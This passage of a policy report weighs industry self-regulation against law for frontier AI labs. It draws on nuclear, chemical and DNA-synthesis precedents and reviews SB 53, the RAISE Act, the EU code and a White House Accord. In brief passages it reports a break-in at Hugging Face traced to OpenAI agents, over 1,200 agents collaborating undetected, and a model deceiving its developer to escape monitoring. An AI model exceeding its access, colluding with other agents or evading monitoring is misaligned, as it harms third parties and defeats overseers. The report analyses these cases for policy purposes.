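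Labs could write a penalty into their contracts with each other, as Alaga and Schuett proposed for pausing agreements. But American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is far larger than any reasonable estimate of the loss. It would be hard to estimate what one lab loses when another secretly keeps training, so a court might refuse to enforce a billion-dollar penalty, and a smaller one might not deter anyone.

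Investors have a more promising claim. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports. A company can be sued over false statements in such a document, and The State of AI, an online publication, argues that frankness about risk will therefore have drawbacks. A vague warning mostly protects the company, since shareholders cannot easily complain about a danger they were told of. But they could sue over a specific statement that was false, such as a claim that an outside evaluator tests every model before release.

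Shareholders sue over their own losses. If a lab broke a promise, gained a lead and saw its shares rise, its shareholders would have no losses to claim, however much danger the lab had created for other people. An accident, however, could lose them money. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* expects safety failures to hurt investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers. Selling shares may also add to the pressure to move fast. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

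Consumer-protection law comes closest to punishing a false promise as such. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. The settlement, final in 2012, included no fine but put the company under a legally binding order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, so it must first obtain an order and then act on a violation of it. In Facebook's case the fine came seven years after the order, a very long delay given how fast AI develops.

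The FTC does not appear to have brought a deception case over a frontier developer's safety promise. It would need a promise that was specific enough to be false and that mattered to customers. It would have a stronger case against a lab that secretly skipped a test it had advertised than against one that openly changed its policy first. Labs therefore face less risk of a penalty if they promise little or change their promises before breaking them.

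### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

Other industries have tried to police themselves for longer. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That December the owners of American nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Three decades later the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied it as a possible model for oil companies. At that time, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years:

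1. A team of about 20 spends two weeks studying the site's data and two weeks at the plant. A third of them are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest come from other companies for that one inspection.
2. INPO grades the site from 1, the best, to 5. The site has to set out how it will fix any problems.
3. Once a year INPO's president meets the 26 chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose plant gets a 4 must explain it on the spot.
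4. The industry's mutual insurer looks at the grades and charges the best plants lower premiums.

About 40% of sites got a 1, and only 10 to 15% got a 3 or a 4. The public never saw the grades, but the people in the room understood them well. They could also see when a company was taking too many risks and offer to lend it staff.

Leaving INPO was close to impossible. The insurer required companies to belong or arrange equivalent oversight, and its board would probably have considered withdrawing cover from one that left. Federal law also made operators share the cost of a serious accident at any plant, and the blogger Devanney calls the result a "suicide pact".

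INPO could also afford good inspectors. It had about 400 employees and a $99 million budget in 2010, and it matched the industry's salaries. By comparison, Anthropic's arrangement with METR began with six people.

### How long it took to stop Peach Bottom

INPO's most famous success, at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, also shows how much it depended on the government. The oil-spill commission describes a grade of 5 as triggering a shutdown. The history in a letter by INPO's president, which the plant's owner forwarded to the government regulator (Austin (1988) signed the covering note), is less tidy:

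| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and warns the company's leaders |
| December 1985 | Another inspection leads to a grade of 5 |
| October 1986 | Some improvement; the grade rises to 4 |
| March 1987 | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission orders the plant to shut after reports of operators asleep on shift |
| September 1987 | INPO again gives the plant a 5 |
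| January 1988 | INPO's president writes to the company's directors about its management |

The plant ran for more than a year after the inspection that gave it the lowest grade, until the regulator shut it down. INPO had seen signs of problems with the operators' attitudes but learned how serious they were only after the shutdown. Staff had played video games and held rubber-band fights in the control room, according to interviews from the company's internal investigation. The company at first refused to let INPO read the interviews, and gave in only after INPO's president insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts.

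INPO could not have closed the plant by itself, but it kept pressing the company after the shutdown. It held managers responsible when they blamed the operators. An industry panel it had convened condemned the company's recovery plan. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs, and other companies learned that a bad report could end a career.

*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's standard history of INPO, presents the industry's transformation as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the operators' shared incentive, since a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Emergency shutdowns did become much rarer, and the commission reports that collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their level in the 1980s. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison,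 and the government also inspected the plants throughout.

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

The chemical industry is a better test, because many companies stayed out of its safety code. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical companies found that the public blamed the whole industry. Their trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, a code of more than 100 recommended management practices. Members had to adopt the code, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress.

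*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. It tracked emissions of 246 toxic chemicals that plants had to report to the government and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. It then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same part of the industry.

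Dirtier companies were more likely to join. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some calculations more slowly. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for failing to follow the code.

The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so someone who looked only at the members would have thought the programme was working. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. If the Accord's signatories have better safety controls in 2028 than in 2026, that will be little evidence that the Accord helped unless other developers have improved less.

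Members may have looked dirtier in the study because they reported their emissions more carefully than others. Emissions are also only one part of safety, and membership seems to have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. With another statistical method the figure was only 0.66, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

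One possible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. Companies may have used the programme's advice where it saved them money. If that is right, an AI code without penalties would do more to stop AI agents from deleting a customer's files than to reduce risks that fall mainly on strangers.

The programme did help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to others after Bhopal, and that this spillover shrank once the industry had set up the programme. That was good for members, but it also gave careful companies less reason to worry about careless ones.

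### Outside certification changed less than its supporters hoped

Critics of the original programme wanted independent checks on members. The Duke Chronicle (2002) reported that the association had announced a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member needed third-party certification. King, citing a government report, later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that his research with Lenox had helped the programme to "achieve its promise".

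*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. Neither result proves that certification had no effect, because accidents are rare and a small benefit would be hard to detect.

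The problem was probably what the auditors checked, not that auditors are useless. Responsible Care told companies which procedures to have but not how much pollution to cut, so a certifier could confirm that a company had a procedure for reducing waste even if its waste hadn't fallen. The Accord's auditors could have the same problem if they check that a lab has a monitoring system but not how many incidents the system missed.

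### DNA synthesis: careful sellers and cheap ones

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem closer to the one AI labs worry about, because a customer could order the genes of a dangerous virus. In 2009 several leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to check customers and the sequences they order. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

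That is impressive for a voluntary scheme, but an attacker needs only one seller in the other 20%. Screening also has to work, and in a test that Kevin Esvelt's team at MIT reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

Sellers that do not screen also have lower costs. Software does most of the checking, but an expert has to look at the orders it flags, and the expert's time does not get cheaper as DNA does. If screening adds $3 to the cost of an order, a careful seller's disadvantage grows from 3% to 15% as the price of the order falls from $100 to $20. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a norm can get harder to keep as the technology improves, even if nobody's attitude changes.

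Governments can remove the disadvantage by changing what customers may buy. Under a framework the US government issued in 2024, federally funded scientists were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. A similar condition on government purchases of AI would reward labs that kept their promises, which is roughly the opposite of what the Pentagon did to Anthropic.

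### How frontier AI scores

These cases suggest five conditions that help an industry police itself, but three cases cannot show which conditions are essential.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | DNA synthesis | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Yes | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Shared reputation | Yes | Yes | Untested | Partly |
| Inspection by informed outsiders | Yes, by peers | Not until 2005 | Limited | Just starting |
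| A costly penalty | Yes | No | Weak | Weak |
| A regulator in reserve | Yes | Not for the code | Weak | Partly |

The condition for cooperation that AI meets best is a small number of firms. Three or four companies lead the field, fewer than the 26 that ran nuclear plants, so each can watch the others. But a developer outside the group can catch up, whereas no company could secretly build a nuclear reactor and start selling its electricity within a year.

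AI developers share a reputation only in part. The break-in at Hugging Face led people to look for similar incidents at every lab, and a catastrophe would probably bring new rules for all of them. But Anthropic also attracts customers and staff by seeming safer than its competitors, so it can benefit when a rival is embarrassed, which was rarely true of nuclear plant owners.

Inspection has begun at Anthropic, and the Accord's auditors should reach the other signatories, but the penalty is the weakest part of the arrangement. If releasing a model early is worth $500 million and a lab has a one-in-four chance of being caught, only a penalty of more than $2 billion would deter it. Of the penalties above, only an exodus of staff or customers, or a fine on the scale of Facebook's, would clearly be large enough, and none is reliable.

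Government enforcement of developers' safety commitments is only partly in place. California already requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The June 2026 federal executive order on testing new models includes no penalty for a developer that opts out, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Fenwick notes that labs may not feel free to refuse, because the government is a big customer. Members of Congress have also proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" in response to the summer's hacks.

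A government threat won't discipline anyone if nobody expects the government to carry it out. The oil-spill commission gives the example of a voluntary scheme, started in 2004, in which the US securities regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks. The regulator's chairman ended the scheme in 2008, after the banks had badly misjudged those risks, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

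### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear operators barely competed. In 1979 most American electricity companies had a monopoly in their own area, and state regulators generally let them recover reasonable costs from their customers. An operator could lend its best engineer to a struggling plant 500 miles away without losing sales. But if Google lent OpenAI its best safety researcher, it would be helping the company most likely to take its customers.

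Much of what INPO recommended also paid for itself more directly, because a well-run reactor breaks down less often and sells more electricity. Some AI safety work pays for itself too, but a lab that holds back a finished model loses sales for as long as it waits. INPO's example is therefore more encouraging for audits and incident reports than for a slowdown.

INPO survived when some states later opened their electricity markets to competition. It still works with the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the two jointly prepared the commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). So competition doesn't necessarily destroy an arrangement like this once it exists, though we can't tell from this case whether fierce competitors could have built it.

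Oil companies are probably a closer match for AI labs. They compete, guard their technology and, as the Oil & Gas Journal pointed out, have more to fear from competition law than regulated utilities do. The oil-spill commission urged them to set up a safety institute like INPO and keep it separate from their lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute, but the lobby group set one up itself in 2011.

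AI also changes faster than nuclear reactors do. Because reactors change slowly, an inspection every two years can catch most problems. A leading AI lab can train several new models in a single year, so an inspector on that schedule would never see most of them. This is a good reason to prefer evaluators who stay at the lab. Those evaluators would still need something like INPO's insurer, which could be a bank, insurer or large customer that reads their findings and gives a careless lab worse terms.

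## Whether cooperation can replace government rules

At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the industry's own inspectors found the problems first, but the government regulator ordered the shutdown. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether AI developers could manage without such a regulator.

One view is that cooperation can replace law. Companies know more about their models than officials do, can change a practice within days, and operate across borders. On this view, if the leading labs agree on good norms and keep them, legislation adds little except delay. The other view is that cooperation complements law. Norms hold only if a government can punish companies that break them, and they give legislators rules that companies have already tried.

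Reactions to the White House Accord divided along these lines. Basu says the accord formalises self-regulation as Washington's response to the year's safety failures, and reports that David Sacks treated it as the end of the work, while Dario Amodei saw it as only a beginning.

The attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa had already rejected self-policing in a letter to Congress dated 23 September, six days before the signing. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans With Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists their five requests: federal oversight of safety testing, government-led investigation of incidents with public findings, safety decisions free from the profit motive, international cooperation on pace, and no federal override of state laws. The Accord's board committees partly address the request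 about the profit motive, but the Accord contains nothing like federal oversight of testing or government-led investigation.

### Can norms do the work of law?

Companies know more than governments about how they built their models and what their own tests found, but a government can obtain much of this information by requiring companies to report it. Even a developer that knows its model well can be unaware of what the model is doing. In August, 15 Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that Hugging Face had detected the July break-in and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own technology was responsible. Outside researchers later found that more than 1,200 OpenAI agents had been collaborating as early as May, according to a September letter. Connecticut Daily Intel (2026) describes both letters in *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*.

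Companies move faster than Congress. Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a system as capable as a country full of geniuses. State legislatures are quicker than Congress. California's SB 53 went from introduction to signature in less than nine months. Companies' speed also makes it easier for them to abandon a norm, as four labs showed when they weakened their pledges to pause.

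The claim about borders is weaker. A lab can apply one safety policy to its product worldwide, but no Chinese developer belongs to the Frontier Model Forum or signed the Accord. Laws can also apply across borders, because a company that sells in Europe must follow European rules wherever it trained its model.

Even if all three claims were true, companies would still have to use these advantages to protect people who are not their customers. The attorneys general accept that the labs may be able to prevent harm by themselves, but write that "their incentives make it unlikely that they will act with sufficient speed". This is the main weakness of the case for replacing government rules with cooperation, because a company's better knowledge of its own risks helps only if the company is willing to act on it.

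### Do norms need law behind them?

Norms can work without law behind them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped penalising what models write in their reasoning, and the Forum's members exchange jailbreaks, though no law required either. Both practices require little of the companies that follow them and also help those companies. Law matters more when a norm requires a company to give up a lot, as with a promise to hold back a finished model.

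Lawmakers have taken some of the content of laws from industry norms. By 2025 the labs had shown that a developer could write a safety framework, run the tests in it and still sell products. They had not shown that frameworks prevent disasters. A legislature that copies an industry practice can therefore be fairly confident that companies can follow the rule, but it has much less reason to think the rule is strict enough.

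### The threat of regulation

Companies may adopt a norm mainly to avoid a stricter law. Suppose a proposed law would cost an industry $100 million a year. If the companies do nothing, the law has a 50% chance of passing, so their expected cost is $50 million. If they adopt a voluntary standard that costs $20 million, the chance falls to 20%, and their expected cost is $20 million + 0.2 × $100 million = $40 million, which is $10 million less than if they do nothing.

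Now suppose the law had only a 20% chance of passing, and the voluntary standard would reduce this to 5%. Doing nothing costs $20 million on average and the standard costs $25 million, so the companies do nothing. A credible threat of regulation can therefore improve behaviour even if no law passes, and a government that rules out legislation also weakens voluntary schemes.

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett report that a greater threat of regulation led American firms to release fewer toxic chemicals. They measured the threat by membership of conservation groups. The AI companies that expanded their safety frameworks before American and European deadlines were preparing for actual laws, so their actions are weaker evidence that a threat alone works.

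The same arithmetic shows why critics distrust voluntary schemes. The companies in the first example want a standard just strict enough to make the law unlikely. If the law would have prevented much more harm than the standard does, the public is worse off.

### Do voluntary schemes delay law?

California offers some evidence. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a stricter version of the later law, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis for SB 53. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, supporters of SB 53 then dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition.

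The labs' voluntary frameworks do not seem to have caused this apparent delay and dilution. The legislature cited them as a reason to act. In the text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it found that major developers had made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers" were reporting consistently or fully enough. The existing norm made it harder to argue that the law required something impossible.

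The charge of delay is more convincing against companies that praise safety in public and resist rules in private. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were at odds with their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Anthropic, by contrast, supported SB 53 and similar legislation in New York and Illinois. The Accord will provide a clearer test. If a signatory hires an auditor voluntarily but lobbies against a bill that would require the same audit, it probably wants to remain free to stop the audits.

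### From promise to statute

The published safety framework has gone further from promise to law than any other practice the labs share. Four sets of rules now build on it:

| Rules | Main addition to the voluntary version | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A duty to publish a framework and comply with it, and a ban on false statements about it | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
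| Illinois, SB 315 | An independent audit every year | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU, code of practice for general-purpose AI | Frameworks and risk reports go to a regulator that can impose large fines | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

SB 53 makes a company answerable for its own promises. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its safety framework, except for statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. California does not have to prove that customers relied on the statement, whereas the Federal Trade Commission might have to. The developer must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, which outsiders watching product launches would miss.

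But each company still chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and it can loosen them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore does far more to make companies honest about their frameworks than to make them cautious. It may even encourage them to promise less, since failing to keep a demanding voluntary promise can now be illegal. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the regime "foundational but limited" and asks whether disclosure is an adequate answer to catastrophic risk.

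Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents disclosure as a way to gather evidence for later regulation. Amodei gives the same reason for Anthropic's early support of transparency laws. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

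SB 53's definition of an incident leaves a serious gap. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These limits help explain why the Hugging Face break-in fell below California's reporting threshold. The European code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches in which nobody is hurt. New York's shorter deadline, 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, will help only with incidents that meet New York's definition.

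The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start two years earlier than those California dropped from its bill would have. The White House Accord also calls for an outside auditor, but a signatory can dismiss its auditor without breaking any law.

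The EU combines a voluntary code of practice with a compulsory law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A company can show that it complies by signing and following the code, or in another way that satisfies the regulator. Meta declined to sign in 2025 but is still bound by the Act, whereas a company that refuses to join the Frontier Model Forum has no obligations to it.

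California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, cites a report that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $65 billion a year by August. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, and the maximum EU fine would be nearly $2 billion. Only the EU fine is large enough to affect a company's decision to release a major model.

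### Voluntary in name

The federal government has taken a different route. It asks companies to cooperate, and they know that it can hurt them if they refuse.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. The institute had no power to stop a launch. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a broader voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that the framework was not intended to require a licence.

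That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model days after its public release, citing national security. Anthropic restored its withdrawn models on 1 July, but OpenAI then limited the release of a new model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues in effect that the United States now licenses models without a licensing law.

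On 4 August the leading companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework for government review. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration decided not to publish the framework, so the public does not know which models it covers or what thresholds it sets. Smaller labs objected. A developer that cannot read the thresholds cannot tell whether its next model will need a review, or whether officials are treating it the same as its larger competitors.

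These arrangements only weakly support the view that cooperation can replace government rules, because the companies were cooperating with a government that had just forced one of them to withdraw its best models. They show that a government can act quickly when it already has a suitable power. But export controls are a blunt way to make a domestic company safer, and outsiders cannot check whether officials apply a secret agreement fairly. Amodei proposes giving government the power to block dangerous models, but only for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

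### Companies outside the club

A voluntary group can usually choose its members, but the companies it most needs may not want to join. Laws can apply to some of those companies anyway.

SpaceXAI, for example, is outside the Forum, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure at the company that connected a breached danger threshold to a decision about release. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they take risk assessments into account before releasing a model, so California has grounds to ask SpaceXAI about that gap. The company cannot claim to be too small for the requirement, because the law counts the revenue of affiliates such as the rest of SpaceX.

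Mistral came last in the Index despite being based in the region with the strictest AI law. It signed the European code, which requires companies to give their frameworks to the regulator but to publish a summary only in some cases, so it may have a framework that outsiders have not seen. That would do more to satisfy the regulator than to reassure Mistral's rivals, who cannot match precautions they do not know about.

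In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance with close ties to the government. They promised to red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and study frontier risks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out in 2025 that Western companies had made similar promises. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have still not published safety frameworks.

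China has relied more on law. Companies must register public chatbots with the authorities and pass a security assessment, and Kahn notes that Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than American ones. The Institute's reviewers thought the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflected this regulation. They criticised Z.ai for "complete passivity" because it left preparation for highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance. Relying on law also carries a risk, because a company that does only what the state requires will be unprepared for dangers the state has not yet considered.

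Some norms may spread to China without an agreement. According to the September letter, at least one Chinese lab reported an incident similar to the one at Hugging Face after the American companies had disclosed theirs.

Once a developer publishes the weights of a model, neither a regulator nor a group of companies can recall the copies, so any effective control has to come before release. SB 53 treats publishing weights as a release, so a large developer must summarise its risk assessments by the time it publishes the weights. But a developer abroad with no staff or property in California has little reason to fear a Californian fine.

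SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later training. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less, so some of the most capable models on the market probably fall outside the law's requirement for a risk report at release. The EU presumes that a model is risky enough for its strictest rules at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face those rules in the EU but not SB 53's framework requirement. California's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definition of the models it covers.

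A company that distils a frontier model may reach similar abilities with a small fraction of the computing power. If it also operates abroad and releases the result openly, it can be beyond the reach of both the Forum and California's law. Governments could still prosecute people who use such a model for crimes, and the original developer could make copying harder. Hospitals, banks and other likely targets would have to improve their defences against the remaining risk.

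### Who gets to write the rules

Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture" by using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. He argues that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that issue driving licences, would make developers wait for approval of their models and handicap the United States against China. Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training.

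Critics use the word "capture" for two opposite strategies. A company can lobby for rules so demanding that newcomers cannot afford to comply, or for rules so weak that it does not have to change. The first strategy is hard to see in California because SB 53 exempts smaller companies from some requirements. A company with $200 million in revenue does not need a safety framework, although if it trains a frontier model it must still publish a short report, disclose critical incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risks. The loss of the audits looks more like the second strategy. The legislature acknowledged a drawback of exempting smaller companies when it found that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future.

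Kahn thinks competition can survive safety rules. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though all must meet health and labour laws. He concedes that large chains probably find compliance easier, but he thinks the public is still better off with the rules. The comparison is less helpful on delay, because a restaurant can serve the same menu for years after an inspection, while a leading lab releases several models a year and might have to wait for approval each time. Sacks's worry about queues is therefore a good argument for giving an AI regulator enough staff and a deadline for each decision.

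Capture is also possible without lobbying. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If six companies in the Forum write those practices, they influence what regulators expect of companies that had no vote on them.

An open process reduces this problem. Independent experts drafted the European code, with contributions from more than 1,000 people and organisations. California's bill went through public hearings, and voters can remove the legislators who passed it. The Accord's signatories were six companies with an interest in its terms, and the public has not seen the August framework. When participation is broad, a small developer can point out that a proposed test costs more than its annual budget before having to run it, although the resulting rule may still be a bad one.

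### A division of labour

Companies, governments or both could take the lead on each task, depending on who has the necessary knowledge and who would bear the harm:

| Task | Best placed to lead | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about jailbreaks and attackers | Companies | The details change quickly and are risky to publish |
| Developing tests and safeguards | Companies, with outside researchers | They have the models and the engineers |
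| Deciding how much risk to the public is acceptable | Governments | Most of those at risk have no say in a company |
| Stopping a dangerous release and punishing deception | Governments | A club cannot compel a company that leaves |
| Negotiating limits with China | Governments | Companies cannot bind foreign states or enforce a treaty |
| Auditing | Both | Companies provide access; the law can guarantee it and protect the auditor's independence |
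| Reporting incidents | Both | Serious cases need a legal duty, while companies can share near misses voluntarily |
| Limiting the pace of development | Both | Labs know what to measure; a law can bind all of them and remove the antitrust risk |

Amodei suggests two ways to organise testing models before release. A government agency could do it, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft, or private organisations could do it under government licence and inspection. The private version would probably be quicker to set up, because groups such as METR already have some of the expertise. But if developers could choose among several licensed testers, they would have an incentive to pick the most lenient. The government could prevent this by assigning the testers and paying them from a fee on all large developers.

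Companies can act before such a system exists. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the attorneys general told Congress they were already working to hold the labs accountable under existing state laws. Labs could help them, and each other, by reporting incidents like the one at Hugging Face even where the statute does not require it. These reports would also give legislators a record of real cases to use in writing a better definition.
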